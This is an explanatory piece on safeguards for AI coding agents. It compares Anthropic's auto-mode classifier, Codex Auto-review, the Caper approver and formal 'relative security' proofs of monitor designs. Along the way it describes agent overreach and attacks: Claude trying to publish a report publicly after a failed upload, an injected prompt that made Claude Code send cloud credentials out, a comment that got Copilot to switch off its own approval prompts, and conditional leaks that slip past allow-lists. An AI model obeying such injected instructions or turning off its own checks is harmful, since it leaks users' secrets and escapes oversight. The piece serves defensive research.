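The agent normally keeps working after a refusal. It receives the refusal as the result of its tool call, with an instruction to find a safer approach and not to work around the block. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Anthropic says auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next.

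After three refusals in a row, or twenty in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In March it ended the run if no user was present. By September it let the agent carry on without the blocked action, so an unattended agent can keep trying other approaches.

The user can also look through recent refusals and allow the agent to retry one, but the classifier checks the retry and may refuse it again. Anthropic tells users to judge the command itself and ignore the description beside it, since the agent or the tool wrote that description.

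### What the second stage costs

Anthropic tested the March version on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real cases of overreach, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless calls blocked | Overreaching actions missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only the calls the first stage flags, so it can release those calls but can't catch anything the first stage missed. It releases about 95% of the harmless calls it reviews, along with 11% of the overreaching actions and 4% of the leaks.

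Out of 10,000 harmless calls, the first stage alone would needlessly refuse 850, while both stages together would refuse 40. If the agent also made 10 overreaching calls, the first stage alone would miss 0.7 of them on average, and both stages together would miss 1.7. Adding the second stage therefore avoids 810 needless refusals but lets through about one more overreaching call. If overreaching calls were ten times as common, it would let through about ten more while avoiding the same number of refusals.

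Wrong refusals matter, even though each may require only one retry and a missed action can delete a database, because after twenty refusals the user has to start answering prompts again. At a refusal rate of 8.5%, an agent that did nothing wrong would reach that limit after about 235 reviewed calls. At 0.4%, it would take about 5,000. Without the second stage, people couldn't leave the agent alone for long, and many would probably go back to turning the checks off.

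Even with both stages, most refusals in this example are mistaken, since 40 of the about 48 calls the pipeline stops are harmless. The true share of mistaken refusals may differ, because Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 10,000 calls were file reads and edits that would have skipped the classifier. If there were many, the false positive rate among calls that need a review would be higher than 0.4%.

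The 17% is uncertain too, because it comes from only 52 cases (a 95% confidence interval is about 9% to 30%). Those cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to, for instance because the user had asked for something vaguer or had approved a similar action before. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

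### Later tests by Anthropic and its contractors

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test auto mode against indirect prompt injection in July 2026. Trajectory used 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen and ran each one ten times per model. A successful attack would have done something irreversible, such as leaking sensitive data or committing fraud. Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 each faced 720 attempts in auto mode, and none succeeded.

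But hardly any attacks succeeded without the check either. With Claude Code's permission prompts turned off, the average attack success rate was 0.09%, or about 2 successes in 2,160 runs if the average covers the same three models. The check had almost no attacks left to stop, so the result is much better evidence that the models resist attacks than that the classifier blocks them.

Ten runs of one scenario are not ten independent tests, so the estimate should rest on the number of different scenarios. No attack succeeded in any of the 72, but attacks could still succeed in up to about 4% of similar scenarios. The attacks had also been optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so they weren't adapted to the newer models or to the classifier.

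The same test also included OpenAI's Codex, which shows more clearly what an automated approver can add. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes Codex's equivalent of auto mode, in which a separate agent decides whether Codex may act outside its sandbox. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, a reduction of about two-thirds. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these figures, so they may be out of date.

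Auto-review has less to decide than auto mode because most of Codex's actions run inside the sandbox without approval. OpenAI reports that Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often with auto-review than in manual mode, and that the reviewer approves around 99% of requests. Like the 97% approval rate for people, that figure doesn't show whether the reviewer refuses the right requests. OpenAI describes auto-review as an addition to a well-designed sandbox and warns that auto-review can make mistakes in adversarial situations.

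Anthropic also worked with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, on a two-week pilot. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and showed Anthropic some that had got past the classifier. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more facts, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo then tested the updated classifier on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. It caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Overall, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

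Because Apollo withheld attacks from Anthropic, this test is fairer than one on examples Anthropic had already studied. But the 7% isn't an estimate for ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weak points. For the same reason, it doesn't show that the classifier got worse after March, when it missed 5.7% of a different set of synthetic leaks.

Anthropic's evidence from real use comes from sessions in May and June that its safety systems had flagged and a model then graded for harm. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have used auto mode for different work. The safety systems may also flag the two kinds of session for different reasons. If they flag more harmless sessions in auto mode, auto mode's percentage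 will be lower even if it prevents no harmful actions.

### Judging a command by its effects

In an independent comparison, *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap. They point out that the text of a command often doesn't show what it will do. For example, a user may ask the agent to remove old build files and recompile the program. The usual command for this runs instructions stored in the project, which may delete only temporary files in one project but also delete the source code in another. An approver that reads only the command can't tell these cases apart.

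Their system, Caper, runs the command before deciding whether to approve it:

1. A program saves the state of the container in which the agent works, then runs the command there with the network disconnected.
2. It records what the command did, including changes to files, attempts to connect to other computers and reads of password files. It condenses this into a short report.
3. A model compares the report with the user's request.
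4. If the model approves, the changes stay. If not, the program restores the saved state and tells the agent why.

Wu and colleagues tested Caper and six existing systems, including auto mode, on two sets of tasks. The first, SABER, has 682 realistic programming requests that can lead to harm if the agent carries them out carelessly. The second has 102 tasks in which a tool in the project secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each of these has a harmless version with the same request and command.

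| Approver | Harm on SABER | Harm with a hidden danger | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper with a simpler agent program | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The auto mode figures come from tests with GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier. Anthropic uses Claude for both, so the figures don't describe the product its customers use. The most useful comparison is between the two middle rows, which had the same agent, approving model and surrounding program. The main difference was that Caper's approver knew what the command had done, which reduced harm by about a third on SABER and by almost nine-tenths on the tasks with a hidden danger.

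Observing what a command actually did helped Caper's approver mostly by letting it recognise harmless commands. When the approver had the whole conversation but no report of what happened, 17.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and it blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. When the model instead predicted the command's effects, harm fell to 3.9%, but the approver still blocked 61.8% of the twins. With the report, it blocked 1.0% of them. Making a text-based classifier stricter wouldn't have achieved the same result.

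Wu and colleagues built both Caper and the second set of tasks, which suits Caper well, and they ran each task only once. They also mention an April 2026 stress test of auto mode by Ji and colleagues, which used requests that left the target or scope of an action unclear.

Running a command first works only if its effects can be undone. Caper can restore a deleted file but can't recall an email, so it disconnects the network. A trial run therefore can't reveal the real effect of a command that has to change a remote server, and such commands are often the ones with the most at stake. It also can't reveal what a program might do in a later run. The median decision took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report, and the container added roughly half a second for each approved command.

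Caper's approver also reads shortened versions of earlier tool results, which Anthropic deliberately withholds from its classifier. Wu and colleagues tell the model to treat all this text as evidence and never as instructions, but they didn't test attackers who adapt to Caper. The approver did even better on the tasks with a hidden danger when it saw only the command and the report, with 1.0% ending in harm and no twins blocked. A developer might therefore be able to add the report without exposing the approver to everything the agent has read, although the report can also contain text that an attacker wrote.

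### When a person is the better approver

In March, Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for someone who had turned the prompts off, but "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reads every command. In August, Anthropic still recommended that users themselves review high-stakes changes to production systems (the ones customers rely on), although the check had blocked many more dangerous commands than the paid testers had.

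The two positions are compatible. A classifier does best with a long series of routine commands, because it examines the five-hundredth as closely as the first and can read complicated shell code quickly. A person knows things that appear nowhere in the conversation: whether "clean up" included the shared branches, whether a colleague still needs the job, or whether a server with a generic name handles payments. Since most of the misses Anthropic examined were mistakes about consent, the user could have settled many of them quickly.

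Human review is also practical when it is needed only occasionally. If one command in a thousand changes a production system, reading that command for two minutes takes much less effort than clicking through the other 999. Suppose the classifier misses 17% of harmful changes and a careful reviewer misses 20%. Together they would miss 3.4% if their errors were independent. The real figure would probably be higher, because a change that the classifier labels as authorised may also look familiar to the reviewer.

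Claude Code lets a user divide the work this way, for example by writing an ask rule for commands that publish code and leaving the rest to the classifier. Telling the agent "don't deploy until I've checked" also works, but less reliably, because the classifier rereads such statements from the conversation each time and Claude Code may drop them when it shortens a long session. A deny rule doesn't depend on the conversation, so it can't be lost this way.

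At launch, Anthropic recommended using auto mode in isolated environments, but by September its documentation listed a sandbox as optional. There is fairly strong evidence that auto mode is better than a person approving actions without paying attention, but it doesn't show that a sandbox is unnecessary. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) warns that every probabilistic defence will miss something and that protection by models isn't enough on its own.

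Sometimes neither the classifier nor the user is likely to stop an attack. In February 2026, before auto mode's release, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine instructions but also told it to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. A check that compares actions with the user's wishes has little basis for blocking an action the user requested, and this user had already been fooled. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have stopped the attack, by blocking the outgoing connection and keeping the credentials where the agent couldn't read them.

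## What a machine-checked proof says about where controls must sit

A limit on an agent's environment helps only if it takes effect before the hostile text does. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) works out what "before" has to mean. Its framework, PlanTERS, describes 25 small example agents mathematically. For each one, Dongol proves whether an injection can make it leak more than it otherwise would, and the answer sometimes depends on the attacker. The proofs are written in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that accepts only valid steps, so Claude Code's help in writing them is no reason to doubt them. People still have to judge whether the definitions describe real agents.

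The tests in the earlier sections measured how often particular attacks worked on particular models, whereas a proof covers every behaviour its assumptions allow, including behaviour no tester has seen.

### Why the usual definition rejects useful agents

The classic definition of confidentiality is noninterference. According to SRI, the research institute where the concept originated, one part of a system doesn't interfere with another if its actions can't affect what the other later sees. For an agent, this means that changing the user's secrets must not change anything the attacker sees.

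Checking whether an agent leaks a secret takes two runs, with the same hostile email but a different secret in each. If what reaches the attacker differs between the runs, the secret has leaked. A single run can't show a leak, because a message containing the number 4711 might contain it whatever the secret is.

Suppose a user tells an assistant to send their calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. Two different calendars produce two different replies, so the assistant violates noninterference even if nobody attacks it. So does any agent whose messages to outsiders depend on private data. A developer could write exceptions, which researchers call declassification, but every task would need its own.

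Dongol's replacement, relative security, comes from work on processors. To save time, a modern processor guesses which instructions a program will need next and runs them early. The Spectre attacks read secrets from the traces that wrong guesses leave. *Relative Security* (Derrick, Dongol and colleagues, 2025) compares such a processor with one that never guesses, and tests only whether the guessing adds leaks.

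For agents, the comparison is with a reference agent. It follows the same plan under the same runtime monitor, but its model never obeys untrusted text, though it still reads the text as data. An agent is relatively secure if every leak it has is also a leak of the reference agent. In symbols, let *S* be the secrets in a run, *U* the untrusted text the agent reads, and *O* what the attacker observes. For any two runs *a* and *b* of the agent with

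*U(a) = U(b)* and *O(a) ≠ O(b)*,

the reference must have runs *a′* and *b′* that start with the same memory and have the same secrets as *a* and *b*, with

*U(a′) = U(b′)* and *O(a′) ≠ O(b′)*.

The reference runs may use a different email from the one the agent receives. If an injection makes the meeting assistant send the calendar, the assistant is still relatively secure, because the attacker could have obtained the calendar by asking for a meeting. The assistant is not relatively secure if the injection makes it add a password-reset code, since no email makes the reference send one.

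This freedom makes the definition too permissive in some cases. Suppose an agent tells strangers whether their guess at a six-digit code is right, and an injection makes it send the code itself. For any two codes, some guess would distinguish them, so the basic definition accepts the injection. But a stranger's guess would be right only one time in a million. Dongol therefore also defines a uniform version, which rejects this injection because it fixes the reference's email independently of the secrets.

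### The summariser with and without a fence

Dongol's main example has a three-step plan:

1. Read a secret, such as the user's account number.
2. Read a stranger's email.
3. Summarise the email for the user.

The agent has a tool for reading the inbox and another for fetching web addresses, but the plan never uses the second. The email contains an instruction to fetch an address on the attacker's server with the account number attached, and the model does this just before step 3. Different account numbers therefore produce different requests. The reference agent never fetches anything, whatever the email contains, so it can't reproduce the leak, which means the agent is insecure.

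A fence is a monitor that, as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text, withdraws every tool an injection could call. Here, the fence removes the fetch tool when the agent reads the email. It silently refuses the injected call, and the agent still writes the summary. The user loses nothing because the task didn't need the web.

The fence theorem generalises this. With a fence, every plan is relatively secure, whatever the email contains and whichever withdrawn tools the model tries to call, as long as no later user input restores those tools. Fenced agents also meet the uniform version.

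The argument compares the agent and the reference step by step, starting from the same secrets and the same email. While the agent follows its plan, both do the same thing. The agent can depart from the plan only after the email has entered its context, and by then the monitor is restricting its calls. The monitor refuses the injected call, nothing changes that the attacker can see, and the reference waits for one step. Therefore, however persuasive the email is, every run of the agent looks to the attacker exactly like a run of the reference.

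It does depend on several assumptions about the rest of the system:

- A trusted program carries out the plan, so the model can't skip or alter its steps.
- Every tool call and every untrusted read goes through the monitor, which acts before the text reaches the model.
- The attacker can't see refusals, and showing the user a reply has no outside effect. A reply that loads an image, as in EchoLeak, breaks this assumption.
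- The attacker can't write to a source that the plan treats as trusted. A calendar that accepts strangers' invitations doesn't qualify.
- Each injection is a single tool call, and the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance.

The last assumption is the least realistic. It allows the injected call's arguments to depend on secrets, but the decision to make the call can't depend on secrets or on an earlier refusal. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an agent that tries another approach after a refusal, as Claude Code does in auto mode.

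An injection can also do harm without making a call. In one of Dongol's examples, the plan sends an email back to its author, so the send tool must stay available. An injected program replaces the stored email with the secret, and the plan then sends the secret to the email's author. Dongol proves that a fence is enough against longer injected programs if they run in a sandbox that discards their changes and the fence covers reads as well as calls.

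A language model's written answer has no such sandbox. In another example, a second model without tools drafts a reply from the user's private notes and a stranger's email. An injection in the email makes the model quote the notes, and the plan sends the draft. Blocking injected tool calls can't prevent this leak, because the injection doesn't add a call. In Dongol's version, CaMeL-style labels on the data stop the leak, but they also block a legitimate reply, because it also draws on the notes.

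### What happens if the fence comes late

Some of Dongol's example agents raise the fence themselves, by calling a lock that disables every tool except the inbox. Only the position of the lock differs:

| Position of the lock | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Before the email | Secure against every attack in the model |
| After the email, before the secret | Leaks what was already in memory |
| After both the email and the secret | Leaks the secret |

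The middle row shows why a developer can't just turn on the control before the agent opens a sensitive file. An injection that acts before the control is on can still send whatever the agent already holds, which in a real product could include the earlier conversation.

In the work on Spectre, a fence is an instruction that makes the processor stop guessing. Derrick and colleagues recommend placing fences as late as possible, because early ones slow the program down. A late fence is safe if it comes before the step that would reveal the secret. An agent's developer can't identify the equivalent step in advance, because the injection determines when the attack happens.

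An agent that handles one email after another must get its tools back at some point. In one example, each new report from the user restores the send tool, but the model's context still contains the previous email. The model follows the instructions in that email and sends the new report to the attacker. Starting a fresh model session for each email, and restoring the tools only then, prevents this. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) similarly proposes restoring withdrawn capabilities only after a context reset or a decision made outside the model.

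The proof for such a loop also requires that the model eventually stops following the injected instructions. An agent that endlessly repeats a refused call leaks nothing extra, but it never reaches the user's next report, so no complete run of the reference matches it.

A fresh session helps only if it clears everything the model retains from untrusted text. Dongol models SpAIware, a 2024 attack in which a web page planted an instruction in ChatGPT's long-term memory. The modelled fence treats that memory as trusted, so the agent can still load images when the instruction returns in the next session. The user's new message then leaks through an image the agent loads. Treating the memory as untrusted text restores the guarantee, but the agent then starts every session unable to load images or save new memories, because it reads its memory first.

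### Approving a tool and approving a call

Dongol also compares two kinds of confirmation step. In both, the user approves a reply before the agent reads the next email.

If the approval covers the send tool, it permits the next message, whatever that message contains. An injection can use it to send a secret, and the monitor then refuses the reply the user meant to approve. If the approval covers the exact call, the monitor permits only that reply, and only once. It blocks an injected message with any other content, and an injected copy of the approved reply sends the attacker only the text the user wanted to send.

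This holds for every injection that tries to send a message, as long as the model doesn't obey the injection forever and the attacker can't see timing. Timing matters because an attacker who gets the same text either way can still learn something from when it arrives. Suppose the injection tells the model to send the approved reply immediately if an account balance is above some amount, and to try a different message otherwise. If the balance is above that amount, the reply goes out early. Otherwise, the monitor refuses the injected message and the reply goes out when the plan reaches it, so the reply's timing can reveal something about the balance.

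This is probably a small risk for an email assistant, because the attacker would have to distinguish a one-step delay from ordinary variation in the speed of models and mail servers. Sending approved messages at fixed times would make that even harder.

The proof assumes that the user's approval is a trusted input, meaning that the user intended to approve that exact call. It does not cover people who approve by reflex, as many Claude Code users seem to.

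### How a permitted address still leaks a bit

The allow-list in PlanTERS lets the agent fetch only one address, a newsletter's, with nothing attached. Dongol proves it secure against two injections. One is an instruction to fetch the attacker's address with the secret attached, which the monitor blocks. The other is an instruction to fetch the newsletter, a request that carries no secret.

The verdict doesn't cover every injection. Suppose the email contains an instruction to fetch the newsletter if the secret is 0 and the attacker's address otherwise. The monitor permits the first request and refuses the second. An attacker who can see whether the newsletter request went out learns whether the secret is 0, although the permitted address never contained it.

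One such request conveys at most one bit, as does a choice between two of ChatGPT's indexed pages. But the attacker can choose the question, and asking whether a six-digit code is below 500,000 reveals more than asking whether it is 0.

Whether this leak counts in the proof depends on what the attacker is assumed to see. Dongol's basic attacker sees the content and order of messages, but the definition compares only runs in which the same number of messages arrives between reads. A missing message therefore doesn't count as a leak, even though a real recipient would notice it. Dongol's timing attacker does detect the leak. A developer who sees only that a design is labelled "secure" could easily miss this difference.

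### Budgets and visible refusals

A budget limits how many times an agent may use a tool. In one example, the agent may send one message per run. An injection arrives before the agent has replied to anyone and makes it use that message to send a password-reset code, so the budget blocks the planned reply. A budget restricts the number of messages but not their content, which is also why GitHub's comment limit didn't stop GitLost.

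In another example, the agent sends its own message first and then reads the email. The budget is already used up by then, so every injected message fails. This order suits an agent that sends a daily report and then sorts the mail. It does not work for answering mail, because the agent would have to reply before reading it.

Refusals can leak data too. In another example, a secret setting determines whether the agent may use an internal tool. An injection makes the agent try the tool, and an attacker who sees an error message learns the setting. Hiding the refused call's arguments wouldn't help, because the tool's name is enough to reveal the setting. With the CaMeL-style labels, showing the refused tool's name is harmless, but showing its arguments can reveal the private notes. Hiding refusals from outsiders altogether is simpler than working out which details are safe to show.

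### Why marking the text proves nothing

Dongol also models Spotlighting, Microsoft's way of marking untrusted text. In PlanTERS, the marking can be any transformation that keeps different texts different, and Dongol proves that the summariser leaks under every such marking.

If a model obeys the unmarked email, some possible model responds to the marked email in exactly the same way, because the marking keeps different texts distinct and the email can still be recognised. A proof that covers every possible model must cover that one too, so the marking doesn't change what can be proved about all models.

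Dongol also proves that the same agent is secure if the model never obeys marked text, so the result doesn't show that Spotlighting is useless in practice. But no proof about the surrounding program can establish how a real model will behave, and the adapted attacks that Nasr and colleagues ran suggest that real models often obey marked text.

A program that removes instructions from the text before the model reads it has the same problem, because someone has to show that it never misses one. Dongol suggests passing on only values in a fixed format, such as dates or amounts of money, which give an attacker much less room to insert instructions than a paragraph does. This doesn't work for a summariser, which needs to read whole paragraphs.

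### Six rules for a monitor

Dongol draws six design rules from these results, each under the assumptions of the proof behind it:

1. Raise the fence at the first untrusted read.
2. Control reads as well as calls.
3. Approve exact calls, not tools. This protects only against an attacker who can't see timing.
4. Spend budgets before untrusted text arrives.
5. Give tools back only in a fresh session.
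6. Keep refusals from revealing a call's arguments.

The rule about reads comes from an example in which the injected program leaks a secret without sending anything. It reads one of two web pages on the attacker's servers, depending on the secret, so the attacker can learn about the secret from the server logs. ShadowLeak also leaked data through reads.

The first rule is also the most restrictive. Dongol applies the fence to a model of the attack on GitHub's MCP server. If the agent loses the tool for opening pull requests when it reads an issue, every plan over the modelled tools is secure, as long as injections can call only that tool. But the user had asked the agent to look at open issues, and fixing one may well require a pull request, which the fence would also block.

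If a malicious MCP server hides instructions in a tool description, a developer might withdraw only that server's tools. Dongol proves that this narrower control is insufficient. The instructions can still direct the agent to misuse a trusted server's mail tool, as in the WhatsApp demonstration.

### Why two secure designs can be insecure together

An agent that is relatively secure with each of two tools alone may not be relatively secure with both, so checking tools one at a time, as developers often do, is not enough. The summariser is secure with only the inbox tool, because it has no way to send anything out. It is also secure with only the fetch tool, because no hostile email reaches it, but with both tools it leaks. Willison's lethal trifecta and Meta's Rule of Two are informal versions of the same point.

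Removing a tool can also make a secure agent insecure. Suppose the plan sends a report to an outsider, and an injection sends the same report to the same outsider by fetching a web address. The agent is relatively secure because the reference also discloses the report. If an administrator removes the send tool, the reference discloses nothing but the injected fetch still works, so the agent is no longer relatively secure.

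The agent in this example leaks no more than it did before. The verdict on it changes because the reference is stricter. Relative security therefore measures only what an injection adds, so a careless plan that sends everything to everyone would pass.

For this reason, Dongol also lets a developer state a limit on what the plan may disclose. The developer checks the limit on the reference agent, where injections have no effect. If the real agent is relatively secure, it obeys the same limit. The fenced summariser's plan sends nothing to outsiders, so by this argument the agent satisfies even noninterference.

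### Harmful actions that leak nothing

The proofs described so far cover only leaks. An injection that makes an agent send the user's calendar twice reveals nothing new, so the agent passes. It would also pass if the injection made it repeat a payment or delete a file.

*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) extends the comparison to actions. An agent has relative integrity if the reference could also do everything the agent does under attack, in the same order and from the same trusted inputs, though perhaps from different untrusted text. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. The agent fails if the email makes it pay a second person as well, because the reference pays only once. It also fails if the email makes it delete a message.

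But if the email only changes the payee to the attacker, the agent passes, because an ordinary invoice naming the attacker would have had the same effect. Dongol regards this as a weakness of the plan, which pays whoever the invoice names. The user still loses the money, so the plan needs its own check on payees.

Dongol judged many of the same example agents by both tests:

| Defence | Prevents added leaks | Prevents added actions |
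|---|---|---|
| Fence at the first untrusted read | Yes | Yes |
| Lock after the untrusted read | No | No |
| Budget spent before the untrusted read | Yes | Yes |
| Budget still available to the injection | No | No |
| Allow-list with one exact address | Yes, for the two attacks modelled | No |
| Approval of the tool | No | No |
| Approval of the exact call | Yes, if timing is hidden | Yes |
| Marking untrusted text | No | No |
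| Second model without tools or labels | No | Yes |

The allow-list fails the test for actions because an injection can still make the agent fetch the newsletter when the user never requested it. Fetching a newsletter is harmless, but if the same rule applied to a tool that cancels orders, an injection could make the agent cancel an order without the user's request.

Two attacks on real products each fail one test and pass the other. EchoLeak fails the test for leaks but passes the one for actions, because Copilot's answers could contain images even without the attack. The reverse is true of CVE-2025-53773, a flaw in GitHub Copilot's coding agent. A comment in a source file made the agent edit its own settings to turn off the approval prompts, and the agent then ran a command without approval. The published demonstration only opened a calculator, so nothing leaked. Keeping the settings where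 the agent can't change them without permission fixes this in Dongol's model, and Microsoft's code editor now asks the user before the agent edits them.

An agent can pass both tests and still be unsafe. Dongol's example is a support desk where a model decides whether a customer's email contains the right credential. If an injection makes the model accept any customer, an attacker no longer has to guess the credential. The agent still passes the test for leaks, because an uncompromised desk also reveals whether a guess is correct, and the test for actions, because a genuine customer would get the same reply.

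Dongol found the same weakness in recorded games of Tensor Trust, in which players protect accounts with prompts. One 18-character input opened 43 accounts that used 36 different access codes. Dongol selected these accounts because the input worked on them, so they don't show how common the problem is. A stricter test called relative robustness rejects such designs by requiring the same reference runs to reproduce both the leak and the actions. Letting ordinary code compare the credentials fixes the problem. A fence would also pass the test, but it would block every reply, so the agent couldn't serve customers.

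### What the guarantee costs

Neither paper measures usefulness. The reference agent runs under the same monitor as the real one, so a monitor that refuses every call would still get a perfect verdict. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, a fence stops a hostile bill from making the agent pay the attacker, but it also stops the agent from paying the bill. Dongol finds that a list of permitted payees blocks much less. The list allows the genuine payment and refuses the attacker's account, but it doesn't prevent a second payment to a listed company.

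Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes FIDES, a similar control for developers that the company released as an experimental feature in May. The developer labels each source as trusted or untrusted and as public or private. FIDES can then block a file-writing tool while untrusted text is in the context, or a tool that posts public comments once the agent has read something private. Dongol describes the summariser's fence as one of FIDES's policies, applied to the whole context.

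Two of Microsoft's design choices weaken the protection. A source that the developer forgets to label counts as trusted, which is the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults. The developer can also replace refusals with approval prompts, which return the decision to the user. Such prompts may be hard to avoid, because once the agent has read one issue from a stranger, the rest of the run normally counts as untrusted. Many developers would find refusals too strict for an agent whose job is to answer such issues.

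Dongol's guarantee also requires the plan to be complete before the agent reads any untrusted text, so it does not cover tasks like those in AgentDyn, where the agent has to change its plan along the way.

Garby and colleagues avoid part of this restriction. They designed a small programming language for agents, called LLMbda, in which a model can write new code during a run and every value carries a label for its source. They used the proof assistant Lean to prove that every program in the language satisfies a form of noninterference. The interpreter they verified also runs the agent, so the running code is less likely to differ from what they proved. The guarantee still allows information to leak through whether a run finishes.

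Useful agents still need exceptions, and in LLMbda the programmer must write each one as an explicit endorsement, which a reviewer can find in the code. The proof shows that endorsing a value as trustworthy doesn't weaken the protection of secrets, but it can't show that the value is trustworthy. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in LLMbda resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. It completed about as many tasks as a version of CaMeL with policy checks turned off.
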